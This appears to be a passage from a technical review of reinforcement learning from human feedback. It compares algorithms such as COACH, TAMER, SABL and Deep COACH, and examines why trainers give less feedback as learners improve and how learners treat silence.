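| Improvement | mostly floundered; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | very poor at first; 29% of runs never improved | the best |

Each learner did best on the type of feedback it was designed for. Q-learning failed on action feedback because the feedback created a positive reward cycle. From the square next to the goal, finishing gives a return of 5, but stepping away and back forever gives 0.99/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50. TAMER and COACH with no eligibility trace avoided this problem because neither adds up future feedback.

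With improvement feedback, TAMER's median run caught up with COACH after about ten episodes, but more than a quarter of TAMER's runs timed out in every one of the 100 episodes.

MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that COACH learns robustly from several kinds of feedback, but in the results they report, no single trace setting did well on all three. With no trace, COACH did badly on task feedback. They tried λ = 0.9 on task feedback but report no result for it on action feedback, where a trace ought to cause trouble. With λ = 0.9, dawdling next to the goal would be worth about 4.7, against 5 for finishing. With the TurtleBot's 0.95, it would be worth 9.7, and COACH could get stuck in the same cycle as Q-learning. The robot's tasks had no finish, so they could not have revealed this problem.

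The simulation also partly answers Poole and Lee's complaint that, without baseline comparisons, it is hard to tell how much COACH gains over ordinary reinforcement learning. On this grid, Q-learning did better than COACH when given the task's own rewards, and COACH's gain came from feedback that Q-learning was not built to use.

Shah and colleagues tested E-COACH, TAMER and Q-learning on a 10 by 10 grid with three kinds of feedback. They ran each combination of learner and feedback ten times, for 150 episodes per run, and averaged the reward. E-COACH and Q-learning earned the maximum reward with all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did badly with reward feedback and had difficulty with advantage feedback.

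This comparison leaves out the original COACH, so it can't show whether the missing discount factor does any harm in practice. Ten runs would also be too few to measure a failure rate like the 14 per cent in the earlier simulation. Q-learning with labels for correct actions failed in the 2017 study but succeeded in the 2021 one. A lower discount factor, or a task that continued after the goal, would explain the success, but Shah and colleagues don't report these details.

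### A learner with no foresight can solve a long task

With exact advantages as feedback, TAMER should in principle succeed even when the reward comes nine steps later, although it considers only the next signal. The trainer has already accounted for future rewards in the advantage, so the learner only has to choose the action for which it is highest.

This procedure is called *policy iteration*, one of the oldest methods for solving such tasks:

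1. Work out the advantage of every action in every state under the current policy.
2. In each state, switch to the action with the highest advantage.
3. Repeat with the new policy until no action has a positive advantage.

Step 2 always gives a better policy unless the current one is already optimal. If the learner's policy in the grid never reaches the goal, it changes first in the square next to the goal, where moving to the goal has a clear advantage. In the next round, moving to that square becomes better than the alternatives, and the improvement spreads back to the start one square at a time.

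Unlike this procedure, TAMER in the simulation received feedback only on actions it took and only in states it visited. These two differences could explain its failures, although MacGlashan and colleagues don't offer an explanation. If TAMER learned early on to avoid the penalized squares and settled into a far corner, it would rarely get near the goal, where the improvement has to begin. In the corner, all actions would be about equally good, so the advantages would be close to zero and TAMER would learn little from them. Work on sampled forms of policy iteration suggests the same weakness. Agarwal's *Variance-Reduced Conservative Policy Iteration* guarantees a near-optimal policy only under assumptions that include adequate coverage of the states.

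TAMER's scores also mixed advantages from different policies, because the policy changed while TAMER was still collecting them. How much this matters depends on how TAMER stores feedback. On the TurtleBot robot, TAMER fitted a model, so each signal moved the prediction towards that signal's value. In the simulation, TAMER added a fifth of each signal to a running total.

The earlier learner, with three actions worth 0, 6 and 10, at first usually chooses the worst. Trying the other two earns advantages of +5.4 and +9.4, so it switches to the best. As the best action becomes a habit, its advantage falls to +0.4, and a model fitted to the signals will come to predict about 0.4 for it. The model still predicts 5.4 for the middle action, based on feedback from the old policy, so the learner switches to that action and must be punished before it stops. A running total avoids this problem because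 advantages near zero barely change it. However, a mediocre action that collected a lot of early praise can take a long time to dislodge.

The simulated TAMER therefore didn't have the forgetting problem seen on the robot, but 29 per cent of its runs still failed. Shah and colleagues' TAMER fits its model to the feedback, and they say it isn't known precisely how TAMER should respond to the advantage. They argue that its greedy choices should be optimal if it can keep up with the changing values.

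Q-learning has a related difficulty. Adding a reward to a task can change which policy is best, but Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the best policy stays the same if the extra reward is the discounted difference of a fixed "potential", a number attached to each state. On average, the advantage has this form: it is the task's reward plus γV(s′) − V(s), with the value function V as the potential. Q-learning would therefore find the right policy if the trainer kept grading against one fixed policy.

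In the simulations, the trainer gives feedback relative to the learner's current policy, so the potential changes whenever Q-learning learns something. This may be why Q-learning often struggled with improvement feedback but sometimes recovered. Shah and colleagues conjecture that gradually decreasing the learning rate could stabilise it, but they leave the question open.

### Putting the critic back

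Sow and Taylor drew a different lesson from the link between COACH and REINFORCE. If COACH with updates at the end of each episode is REINFORCE with feedback in place of reward, they reason, then methods that make REINFORCE steadier should also help COACH. Their algorithm, Variance-Reduced COACH (VR-COACH), restores the critic that COACH left out. The critic learns to predict the discounted sum of the person's future feedback, and the policy learns from the temporal-difference error δ, computed with the person's signal in place of the task's reward. Unlike in COACH, the policy keeps learning when the person gives no signal, because the critic's predictions can still change from one state to the next. The manuscript carries a 2021 conference heading but doesn't seem to have appeared in the proceedings.

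This has a benefit and a danger, neither of which Sow and Taylor discuss. Suppose a generous trainer adds a constant c to the feedback at each step of a task that goes on indefinitely. The critic's value estimate rises by c/(1 − γ) in every state, and c cancels out of δ, which leaves the advantage. But if one action ends the task, that action loses the future praise included in the critic's estimate, which lowers its δ by γc/(1 − γ). With c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this penalty is 9.9, so a little generosity can outweigh a large reward for reaching the goal.

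Sow and Taylor first tested VR-COACH on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. A program gave feedback of +1 when the car accelerated in the direction it was already moving, and −1 otherwise. Over 30 runs, all three algorithms learned the task, VR-COACH fastest. The final scores were about −120 for VR-COACH, −140 for COACH and −150 for TAMER, presumably with one point subtracted per step, as is usual in this problem. The program's feedback did not depend on the learner's policy, so the results show that a critic can speed up learning from consistent labels, but not whether it helps with advantage feedback.

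A deep-learning version also learned faster than Deep COACH and Deep TAMER in a simple navigation task in Minecraft, again with feedback from a program. But when ten people trained the agents to play the Atari game Bowling, Deep TAMER was ahead of both other algorithms after 15 minutes. Sow and Taylor attribute this to the game's sparse and delayed reward, but the agents were learning from people's feedback, which need not be sparse or delayed. People's bias toward positive feedback could also have misled the critic, and the experiment had no condition that would separate the two explanations.

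## Why does feedback thin out as the learner improves, and what should the learner make of silence?

People who train a learning agent tend to give less feedback as it improves. MacGlashan and colleagues see this as a sign that feedback depends on the learner's current policy, because the advantage of an action shrinks towards zero as the learner adopts it. They add that trainers may also get tired. The learner should carry on as it is if the trainer is silent out of satisfaction, but silence caused by tiredness gives it no information about its behaviour.

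### Three studies of declining feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which trainers tapered their feedback. The longest was of Cobot, a software agent in the online world LambdaMOO. Every few minutes, Cobot either kept quiet or tried to liven up the room, for example by suggesting a topic or starting a "roll call", a word game in which people repeat a phrase to show agreement. Users could type a command to reward or punish it, and Cobot also treated gestures such as a hug or a spank as weaker feedback. In *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2001) report that 254 users gave it 3,171 rewards and punishments over five months. Cobot took 63,123 actions in that time, so at most about one in 20 got any response.

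The average reward per action fell over the five months. The total amount of feedback, counting both rewards and punishments, also fell, so users had not just become more critical. Isbell and colleagues' best evidence comes from two keen trainers, User M and User S. User M gave feedback 594 times, nearly a fifth of the total, and Cobot's policy for this user came to choose roll calls 99 per cent of the time. For User S, Cobot learned to comment on the mood of the room 38 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for a random choice among its nine actions. Both users gave less feedback over the months.

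Isbell and colleagues take this as strong evidence that satisfied users stop responding. The evidence is fairly convincing for User M but less so for User S, whose policy still chose other actions most of the time. They also don't say whether they counted only the actions each user was present to see, so some of the decline could come from users visiting less often.

Ho and colleagues had 37 people train a scripted dog over eight game days. Praise for correct steps fell from day three to day eight (p < 0.001) but stayed positive. On the last day, the dog's loop up the path and back through the garden earned an average total of +0.67, compared with +1.20 in the earlier experiment on isolated steps. Of the 37 trainers, 24 still gave the loop more praise than punishment. Ho and colleagues suggest that some teachers were trying to "wean" the dog off rewards. Participants responded to every step,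 so this study shows praise getting smaller, not less frequent.

In the remaining study, *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012), students trained a TAMER agent that chose where to place each piece in Tetris. The researchers told 27 of the students that the agent was learning from their feedback, and another 30 that they were critiquing a recording. The main hypothesis was that people who knew they were teaching would sharply reduce their feedback once the agent played reasonably well, and that this might harm its learning.

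The two groups gave feedback about equally often over 720 pieces. The data were about 4.7 times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did, so the result reflects more than a small sample. This is weak evidence against the idea that trainers go quiet because they think the job is done, since critics of a recording have no job to finish. But the instructions told everyone to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move, and people pressed often. In the next experiment, Knox and colleagues asked people to respond only if they felt it was necessary, and people gave feedback less often. A trainer's silence therefore depends partly on the wording of the instructions.

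MacGlashan and colleagues cite the Tetris study as evidence that feedback declines, but its statistical tests compare groups and don't measure how much feedback falls over time. Together, the three studies make a decline likely, but they give no common figure for its size.

### Four explanations

Trainers might taper because there is less to improve, because they are satisfied with the result, or because they are tired or bored. These explanations make different predictions about what happens when the learner does not keep doing well:

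| Explanation | Learner keeps doing well | Learner gets worse | Learner never improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less left to improve | feedback fades | returns, mostly as punishment | continues, unless the learner always does the same thing |
| Satisfaction | fades | returns once the trainer notices | continues |
| Fatigue | fades | stays low | fades |
| Boredom | fades | may return, because something new is happening | fades |

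All four predict the same thing for a learner that keeps doing well, so a taper alone can't separate them.

Fatigue is a poor explanation for the dog-training result. Ho and colleagues' participants graded at most 48 steps, and their praise fell by different amounts for different steps (p < 0.01), whereas tired people would probably respond less to everything. Fatigue also can't explain why, in the scripted-dog experiment, some people punished a step that others praised. Fatigue is more plausible in Tetris, where people judged hundreds of pieces.

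Boredom explains the chat room feedback well. Isbell and colleagues found that LambdaMOO users valued novelty, so a popular feature could later irritate them. One user especially disliked roll calls when there had been many of them or when Cobot repeated the same one. This looks like policy-dependent feedback, because the same action gets a worse response once it has become a habit. However, the user's taste has changed, not just the standard of comparison. A joke is worse the tenth time someone hears it, whereas a dog that keeps off the flowers for the tenth time is doing as well as it did the first time.

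Satisfaction is harder to tell apart from the learner having less to improve, but the two explanations predict different responses to mistakes. Isbell and colleagues say that satisfied users feel no need to reward correct actions or punish an occasional mistake. If feedback follows the advantage function, a good learner's rare mistakes should get the strongest punishment. Isbell and colleagues don't report how users responded to Cobot's late mistakes, so we can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

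The advantage function also makes a less obvious prediction about the total amount of feedback. Suppose the learner has two actions in some state, the better one is worth 4 more than the other, and the learner chooses it with probability p. Ignoring the sign, the average feedback per visit is

$$p\,(1-p)\times 4 + (1-p)\,p\times 4 = 8p(1-p)$$

This is 0.72 when p is 0.1, rises to 2 when p is 0.5, and falls to 0.72 at 0.9 and 0.08 at 0.99. Trainers should therefore give more feedback while the learner is changing its habits and less once the new habit is firm. Tiredness or boredom would not explain a rise in the middle, but none of the three studies tested for one.

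As praise gets smaller, it can also get rarer. Suppose a trainer has only a +1 button and a −1 button, and presses neither when the advantage is between −0.5 and 0.5. In the example, this trainer would stop praising the better action once the learner chose it more than 87.5 per cent of the time, but would still punish mistakes.

### Does feedback return when the learner gets worse?

Knox and colleagues tested something close to this in their second experiment, in which 79 people trained TAMER agents at Tetris:

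- *Greedy* (19 people): the agent always made the move with the highest predicted feedback.
- *Reactive* (30 people): the agent tended to make worse moves when its trainer went quiet. It kept a running measure of how often the trainer responded, with about 80 per cent of the weight on the latest piece. The lower the measure, the more likely the agent was to pick a poor move.
- *Yoked* (30 people): the agent misbehaved according to the feedback record of someone in the reactive group, and so not in response to its own trainer.

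Knox and colleagues expected the reactive group to give the most feedback, but the groups did not differ reliably across all participants. They then looked only at people whose agents had learned to clear more than ten lines a game, because a deliberately bad move doesn't stand out if the agent already plays badly. In this subset, the reactive group gave feedback most often, but its difference from the greedy group was significant only at p < 0.1.

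Knox and colleagues describe this as the first evidence that misbehaviour causes teachers to pay more attention. The evidence is weaker than that, because they chose whom to include partly by how the training turned out. Only 10 of the 30 people in the reactive group remained, compared with 16 of the 19 in the greedy group. People who can train an agent designed to keep making bad moves are probably persistent, and might have given any agent plenty of feedback. The yoked group went through the same selection and gave less feedback than the reactive group, which supports Knox and colleagues' interpretation, but they don't report a test of that difference.

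In all three groups, the successful trainers gave more feedback than the full sample. If satisfaction were the main reason for silence, people with good agents should have given less. One possibility is that more feedback produced better agents. Another is that people with hopeless agents gave up, in which case silence can also come from discouragement.

The agents that misbehaved got more feedback but, in the full sample, ended up playing worse than the greedy ones (p = 0.015 and p = 0.024). Knox and colleagues suspect that feedback on bad moves teaches an agent to tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, when it needs to tell the best move from the second best. Frustrated trainers may also have given worse feedback.

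### What keeps trainers going

Li, Hung and colleagues found in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* that changing what trainers saw on the screen made a large difference to how long they trained, which would be unlikely if trainers ran out of energy at a fixed rate. People could train a Tetris agent over the internet as often as they liked for seven days. Of the 70 people recruited, 51 provided usable data. A control group of 16 saw only the game. Another 16 also saw a bar chart of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game. The other 19 saw a chart of the agent's uncertainty, which was high when the current position was unlike those that had received feedback before.

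| Compared with the control group | Performance chart | Uncertainty chart |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent training | 220% more (p < 0.02) | 128% more (p = 0.05) |
| Pieces placed during training | 565% more (p < 0.01) | 274% more (p = 0.076) |
| Feedback button presses | 165% more (p = 0.034) | 390% more (p = 0.016) |
| Lines cleared per game at the end (control: 926.5) | 1,241.8 (p = 0.267) | 645.1 (p = 0.24) |

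Everyone in the control group stopped before 3,000 pieces, while the longest training run lasted about 20,000. The task was the same, so the control group probably stopped because they lost interest or thought the agent was good enough, not because they were exhausted.

The group with the performance chart placed 6.65 times as many pieces as the control group but pressed the buttons only 2.65 times as often, so its rate of feedback per piece was about 40 per cent of the control group's. The group with the uncertainty chart gave about 30 per cent more feedback per piece than the control group. Li and colleagues suspect that people in this group were trying to lower the uncertainty bars, which changed when they gave feedback. Some of their button presses may therefore have been partly a response to the chart and not to the quality of a move.

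The uncertainty group's feedback tapered much more slowly than the other groups' did, although its agents were not learning any better, which is a problem for any simple model of silence. A trainer who responds less may have less to correct or may just have less to look at. We can't tell from Li and colleagues' figures which mattered more, partly because people who trained for longer also had more time to taper. The differences in final performance are also too uncertain to show that one chart produces better agents.

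### Thinned rewards and two kinds of extinction

Animal trainers often reduce rewards on purpose. They may give a treat for every correct response at first, then for every second or third, and later at unpredictable intervals. Psychologists call rewarding only some correct responses an intermittent schedule. When the treats stop completely, an animal trained this way usually keeps up the behaviour for longer than one that got a treat every time, probably because it is used to responding without a treat.

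Thinning a schedule in this way means giving the same-sized treat less often, whereas a trainer who follows the advantage function responds every time, but with less and less praise. Thinning saves the trainer effort, but shrinking the praise does so only if it becomes too small to be worth giving.

In psychology, *behavioural extinction* happens when a learned behaviour fades because the reward for it has stopped. Feedback extinction happens when the trainer stops responding almost completely because the learner now performs well, and it can cause behavioural extinction. If a dog sits only for treats, and its owner stops giving them because it now sits reliably, the dog may stop sitting.

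Whether this happens to an artificial learner depends on its algorithm. Cobot's policy was still to choose roll calls for User M almost all the time, although User M was giving less feedback than before.

### How different learners treat silence

An algorithm that treats feedback as reward to accumulate will treat silence as lost reward. Suppose it has learned to expect a reward of 1 for an action, and it moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result. If the trainer stops responding, the estimate falls to about 0.35 after ten silences. The algorithm will then prefer a mediocre action that earned an estimate of 0.5 early on and that it has not tried since, even though the trainer never meant the silence as a penalty. If people use reward and punishment to communicate, as Ho and colleagues argue, a trainer can stop praising once the learner has understood.

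TAMER avoids this by ignoring silence. COACH also leaves the policy unchanged when feedback is zero, but for a different reason. If feedback is the advantage, zero means the action was about as good as what the learner usually does. MacGlashan and colleagues say this combats forgetting. It is also safe if the trainer has stopped watching, since COACH makes no change either way.

COACH learns nothing from its mistakes when a trainer deliberately stays silent after them, as most of the people in Loftin and colleagues' studies did. It can still learn from these trainers, because their praise makes the right action more likely.

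SABL does learn from them. It assumes that the trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after an action that looks correct with probability μ⁺, and stays silent after one that looks wrong with probability μ⁻. The probability of silence is then

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{correct}) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mu^+ + \varepsilon\,\mu^-$$

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\,\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\,\mu^-$$

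If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, silence is equally likely after a right or wrong action, so the learner can't learn anything from it. If μ⁻ is larger, silence suggests a mistake, and if μ⁺ is larger, it suggests that the action was right. SABL needs these values in advance, but an extended version called I-SABL infers them. For example, if explicit feedback has shown which action is correct in one situation, I-SABL can check how often the trainer stayed silent after that action and after others.

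Loftin and colleagues tested both algorithms by asking people to teach an animated dog to chase rats away from a field. The dog had to learn which of four directions to run for each of the 12 places a rat could come from. In the first study, SABL learned all 12 responses in 53 per cent of sessions. A learner that ignored silence, like TAMER, did so in 17 per cent, and one modelled on Cobot, which counted silence as a reward of zero, did so in 19 per cent. These two learners also differed from SABL in other ways, such as adding up repeated signals instead of using only the latest one.

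The second study is better evidence that silence is useful, because it compared SABL with I-SABL, which differs mainly in that it infers the trainer's habits. I-SABL learned all 12 responses in 50 per cent of sessions and SABL in 23 per cent (p < 0.01). But both studies were small, and only 26 of the 43 participants in the second finished training even one dog.

Neither study shows how SABL would handle a trainer who gives less feedback as the learner improves. Participants could end the session when they felt the dog had learned the task, so a satisfied trainer could leave instead of going quiet. In longer training, this trainer might stay and say nothing. Suppose SABL assumes the reward-only trainer from the earlier example, who misjudges one action in ten. Each "good" then multiplies the odds that an action is correct, relative to any alternative, by nine, and each silence divides them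 by nine. If the trainer praises the action five times and then stays silent six times, SABL will select some other action as correct. I-SABL might detect that silence had become more common after correct actions, but it still assumes that the trainer's habits are fixed.

How a trainer tapers feedback therefore matters as much as whether they taper it. The table compares four learners whose trainer used to give +5 every time they took a particular action.

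| Learner | Praise shrinks to +1 | +5, but only one time in five | Praise stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores silence (TAMER) | prediction falls towards 1 | prediction stays at 5 | prediction stays at 5 |
| Counts silence as zero | estimate falls towards 1 | estimate falls towards 1 | estimate falls towards 0 |
| COACH | keeps strengthening the action, in small steps | keeps strengthening it, in occasional larger steps | no change |
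| SABL, if it assumes silence marks mistakes | still counts each signal as full praise | counts four silences against each praise | counts every silence against the action |

COACH is the only one of the four that never weakens the action. A trainer can still mislead it by falling silent about a good habit while still praising a merely acceptable alternative, because then only the alternative gets stronger. TAMER handles complete silence and less frequent feedback well, but not weaker praise.

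### How faint praise can undo TAMER's learning

In their preprint, MacGlashan and colleagues describe how they made this happen on the TurtleBot. They wanted the robot to stay still whenever it could see a pink ball, and to drive forward if it could see only a cylinder. They first showed it the ball alone and used many rapid button presses to reward it for staying. TAMER added these up into a large signal. Next, they showed it the cylinder alone and trained it to drive forward. When they showed it both objects, the robot correctly stayed still. They then rewarded it once for staying, and it drove forward.

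To see why, suppose that TAMER predicts feedback of 5 for staying and 3 for moving when both objects are in view. These numbers are only illustrative. TAMER chooses to stay because 5 is higher, and the trainer gives +1. TAMER then moves its prediction towards 1. With a step size of 0.6, the new prediction is

$$5 + 0.6 \times (1 - 5) = 2.6$$

The estimated value of staying is now below 3, so the robot moves. The trainer meant "yes, keep doing that", but TAMER lowered its estimate for staying in response to the signal.

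A smaller step size only delays the problem. With a step size of 0.1, the prediction falls to 4.6 after one mild reward and below 3 after seven. It would have stayed at 5 if the trainer had given no feedback. Under COACH, any praise, however faint, makes the robot more likely to stay.

MacGlashan and colleagues built this case to expose the weakness, so it doesn't show how often the problem would occur with ordinary trainers. Li and colleagues' control group trained TAMER agents that cleared more than 900 lines a game on average, so the weakness doesn't keep TAMER from learning Tetris. TAMER would have lost little if those trainers mostly stopped giving feedback rather than giving weaker feedback.

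### Letting the learner ask

Another approach is for the learner to request feedback, so that it doesn't have to interpret silence. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika, 2025) proposes SPARQ, in which the learner asks for help only when its performance gets worse or has stopped improving for some time. The learner can make a limited number of requests and must wait after each one before asking again.

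They tested it on a simulated robot arm that learned to pick up a cube, with a program in place of the human overseer choosing the action when the learner asked. By the end of training, SPARQ succeeded every time and used 13.2 per cent of its budget. A learner that always asked also succeeded every time but used 26.6 per cent, and one that never had help succeeded 61 per cent of the time. A learner that asked at random matched SPARQ's success and used 12.6 per cent, which Muraleedharan and Anamika attribute to the simplicity of the task. They also report that SPARQ learned faster and more steadily than the random learner, but a single simple task is only weak evidence that asking when progress stalls is the better strategy.

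SPARQ would also be hard to combine with COACH. The robot arm detects when it is stuck from its distance to the cube and a reward for grasping it. In COACH's setting, the learner's only measure of success is the trainer's signals. If the learner relied on recent praise, a satisfied trainer's silence would look like a drop in performance, and the learner would ask for more help as it improved.

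## Does the method still work with a deep network?

On the TurtleBot, MacGlashan and colleagues built the image features by hand, and COACH only had to learn how to weight them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, by Dilip Arumugam and colleagues, describes Deep COACH, which trains a neural network from live feedback to let an agent learn directly from images. Michael Littman worked on both COACH and Deep COACH.

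Agents trained with a deep-network version of COACH learned two tasks in Minecraft within 10 to 15 minutes, from fewer than 100 feedback signals. That version makes several additions to COACH, some of which change how the algorithm uses a trainer's feedback.

### Why a weighted sum of pixels is not enough

The same kind of policy, which computes a weighted sum for each action, could in principle take raw pixels as input. The Minecraft images are 84 by 84 pixels with three colour channels, or 21,168 numbers, so a policy with three actions would need about 63,500 weights.

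A trainer who gives 100 signals can't set that many weights sensibly. Each weight also belongs to one spot in the image, so if the trainer praises the agent for walking towards a gold block in the middle, the agent learns almost nothing about a block on the left. A weighted sum also can't express conditions that depend on several pixels together, such as "there is a wall ahead and the block is to my right".

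A deep network can express such conditions, but it usually has far more parameters and needs far more data. Most of the additions in Deep COACH are meant to help the network learn from very little feedback.

### Learning to see before the training starts

The first addition is a *convolutional autoencoder*, a pair of networks that learn from images without any feedback from the trainer. One network, the encoder, compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the other rebuilds the image from that list. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the difference between the rebuilt image and the original. The second network can rebuild the image well only if the list keeps most of the important information in it.

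Arumugam and colleagues collected 10,000 images from an agent that moved at random, and trained an autoencoder that compressed each image to 100 numbers. They then kept only the encoder and froze it. The trainer's feedback changes only two small layers on top, which have at most 30 hidden units and a few thousand parameters in all.

Warnell and colleagues had already used this method in Deep TAMER, whose encoder has 76,035 parameters that the network would otherwise have had to learn from the trainer's feedback. Arumugam and colleagues say that freezing the encoder also reduces the risk that new feedback will erase what the network has learned, and allows the same encoder to be reused for several tasks in the same environment.

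The weakness is that the autoencoder is trained without information about the task. It learns to rebuild whole images, so it may lose a small object that matters a great deal to the trainer. Its training images also come only from a random agent. Neither problem is likely to show up in a plain room with one gold block.

### Replaying the trainer's signals

Real-time COACH uses each signal once, whereas Deep COACH stores signals in a *replay buffer* and learns from them repeatedly. Each entry in the buffer is a window of up to ten consecutive decisions, ending with one the trainer praised or punished. When a signal arrives, the algorithm stores the current window and starts a new one. If the trainer has been silent for more than ten decisions, the algorithm keeps only the latest ten.

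Each window has its own eligibility trace, which starts at zero. With a decay rate λ of 0.35, the decision the signal was for gets about 65 per cent of the total weight, and the latest three decisions get about 96 per cent. Limiting each window to ten decisions therefore makes very little difference.

The replayed decisions come from older versions of the policy, which chose some actions more or less often than the current one does. To correct for this, Deep COACH multiplies each decision by an *importance ratio*, which is the probability of the action under the current policy divided by its probability when the agent took it:

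$$e \leftarrow \lambda\, e + \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(s,a)}{\pi_{\text{then}}(s,a)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{now}}(s,a)$$

Suppose the agent turned left when the probability of turning left was 0.4, and the trainer punished it. If that probability has since fallen to 0.1, the ratio of the new probability to the old is 0.25, so the old punishment now has a quarter of the weight. Without the ratio, replaying the feedback from the buffer would keep punishing the agent at full strength for something it has nearly stopped doing.

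### Keeping the policy easy to change

The next addition is a bonus for *entropy*, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions. Arumugam and colleagues give the bonus a weight of 1.5, which they describe as high, so Deep COACH constantly pushes the policy towards equal probabilities.

If there were only one state, with three actions, and every replayed window ended in praise for the same action, the entropy bonus would hold that action's probability at about 0.6 instead of letting it keep climbing towards 1. This estimate leaves out the trace and the importance ratio.

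Keeping the policy from committing fully to any action makes the agent respond quickly to correction. Negative feedback changes the agent's preference for an action with a probability of 0.6 by 40 times as much as for one with a probability of 0.99. Arumugam and colleagues argue that trainers who can't see their feedback working will get frustrated and may give up. They also expect trainers to make mistakes, which are easier to recover from if the policy never commits fully.

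Finally, the agent always takes the action with the highest probability. If it drew actions at random from a policy that gave them nearly equal probabilities, it would jitter and the trainer would struggle to judge it. Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge that the theory behind the importance ratio requires random draws, but think confusing the trainer would be worse. They say the original COACH also took the most probable action, although Real-time COACH as published draws actions from the policy.

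The entropy bonus here only makes it easier for feedback to change which action is most probable. Poole and Lee explain that it encourages exploration, which is usually true because a more even policy tries more actions. But the agent here is greedy, so it always takes the most probable action, whether that action has a probability of 0.4 or 0.9.

### One step of the algorithm

With all the parts in place, Deep COACH repeats the following at every time step:

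1. Look at the current image, take the action with the highest probability and record that probability.
2. Collect any feedback, which is −1, 0 or +1, and attach it to the decision one step earlier, to allow for the trainer's reaction time.
3. If the feedback is not zero, cut the current window to its last ten decisions, store it and start a new one.
4. Draw 16 windows at random from the buffer. For each one, work out the trace and multiply it by the signal at the end of the window. Then average the results.
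5. Add 1.5 times the gradient of the entropy in the current state, and change the two top layers in the resulting direction, with a learning rate of 0.00025.

The paper implies two different lengths for a step. It gives the one-step delay as "just over 1s", but also says that the researchers slowed the game so that the agent took four actions a second. The longer step fits the reported training times better, since 500 steps would take about ten minutes at 1.2 seconds each and about two minutes at four a second.

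Replay lets the algorithm learn from the same signal many times. If a trainer gives 100 signals spread evenly over 500 steps, the algorithm will replay the first one about 400 times, the fiftieth nearly 60 times and the ninetieth about nine times. This reuse is probably the main reason so few signals are enough, but it also gives the earliest feedback by far the most influence.

Unlike the original COACH, the algorithm also keeps learning when the trainer gives no new feedback, because steps 4 and 5 still run. The agent then changes in response to old feedback and the entropy bonus.

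### Two tasks in Minecraft

Arumugam and colleagues tested Deep COACH in a room of 10 by 10 squares with a gold block in the centre. The agent could go forward, rotate left or rotate right. The two tasks were:

- *Goal navigation*: the agent starts at a random place, facing the block, and must reach it. The researchers scored each attempt at +200 for reaching the block and −1 for each step, with a limit of 200 steps. They ran five trials.
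- *Perimeter patrol*: the agent must keep walking clockwise round the edge of the room. The researchers ran three trials of 500 steps, and measured the agent's distance from the centre and its angle around it.

The agents never received the scores. The patrol task is easier to teach than to write down as a reward. Arumugam and colleagues point out that an ordinary learner earning points at each corner would stay in one corner and collect them.

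Two of the authors trained the agents. They compared Deep COACH with Deep TAMER, which used nearly the same network, and with the original COACH, which learned a weighted sum of the frozen encoder's 100 numbers. The comparison with the original COACH therefore shows how well a linear policy does with good general-purpose features rather than raw pixels.

| | Goal navigation | Perimeter patrol |
|---|---|---|
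| Deep COACH | reached the block consistently after a few attempts | circled the room, with brief lapses late on |
| Deep TAMER | reached the block consistently after a few attempts | went round more slowly, with frequent stops |
| COACH | reached it sometimes, but failed to generalise | kept its distance from the centre, but moved irregularly |

The COACH agent sometimes got stuck repeating one action, and no amount of feedback could change it. Arumugam and colleagues suspect that this comes from mapping so many inputs directly to so few outputs. The update rule could also be the cause. Once an action's probability is close to 1, negative feedback hardly changes it, and the agent never tries another action that the trainer could praise. If this is right, the entropy bonus may have helped Deep COACH more than its extra layers did. The experiment can't show which helped more, because the COACH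 agent had neither and the researchers didn't test Deep COACH with just one of its additions removed.

Late in the patrol, the Deep COACH agent occasionally cut through the middle of the room. The researchers attribute this to a few bad updates from the replay buffer and report that the agent almost always recovered after a few more updates. Deep TAMER sometimes forgot the task permanently. It also got stuck in a loop of turning left and right, which the researchers attribute to how it assigns credit. Each signal applied to everything the agent had done between 0.2 and 2 seconds earlier, so signals close together could apply to the same turns.

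These results show that the method can work with a deep network, but not how reliably. Both trainers knew the algorithm and did a practice run before each trial. The researchers also tuned the settings informally over a long period, and they say they were not trying to show that most users would succeed. Poole and Lee add that the tests cover few environments and, like those of the original COACH, leave out ordinary reinforcement learning.

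### What the trainers gave

The researchers recorded every feedback signal. In goal navigation, the great majority of the feedback was negative and came early, when the trainers were discouraging wrong behaviour. They gave less feedback as the agent improved. Feedback declined in the patrol task too. Towards the end, it rose briefly as the trainers corrected lapses, then almost stopped while the agent did the task correctly.

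This is a clear case of feedback extinction. Arumugam and colleagues take the decline as a sign that feedback is policy-dependent, but it is weak evidence for that. A trainer who used a fixed standard, punishing every wrong action and ignoring every right one, would produce the same pattern, because an agent makes fewer mistakes as it improves. Fatigue could also explain some of the decline, although not the brief rise. In addition, the trainers were researchers who expected feedback to taper.

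### Why a greedy agent needs punishing

The early punishment fits badly with the idea that trainers grade by the advantage, because the advantage is zero for any action the learner always takes. A greedy agent takes the same action in a given state until an update changes which action it ranks highest. A trainer who strictly followed the advantage would give no feedback while the agent turned in circles, so the agent would never learn. Arumugam and colleagues don't discuss this problem.

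Deep COACH in effect has two policies. The network stores one as action probabilities, which the update is meant to improve. The agent displays the other by always taking the most likely action. Suppose turning left is the most likely action, with a probability of 0.4, but is worse than the alternatives. It has a negative advantage under the stored policy, so punishing it is correct. But the trainer can't see the probabilities and sees only an agent that always turns left. Under that displayed policy, turning left has zero advantage, so the trainer would have to punish it for some other reason, such as that it is wrong. Participants in the scripted-dog experiment did this when they punished the steady dog for what it always did.

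One point in favour of the advantage account is that the agent's displayed behaviour didn't stay fixed for long. Its policy gave the actions nearly equal probabilities and changed at every step, so the agent may have switched actions often enough to look like a learner with mixed habits. There is no record of what the trainers thought its usual behaviour was.

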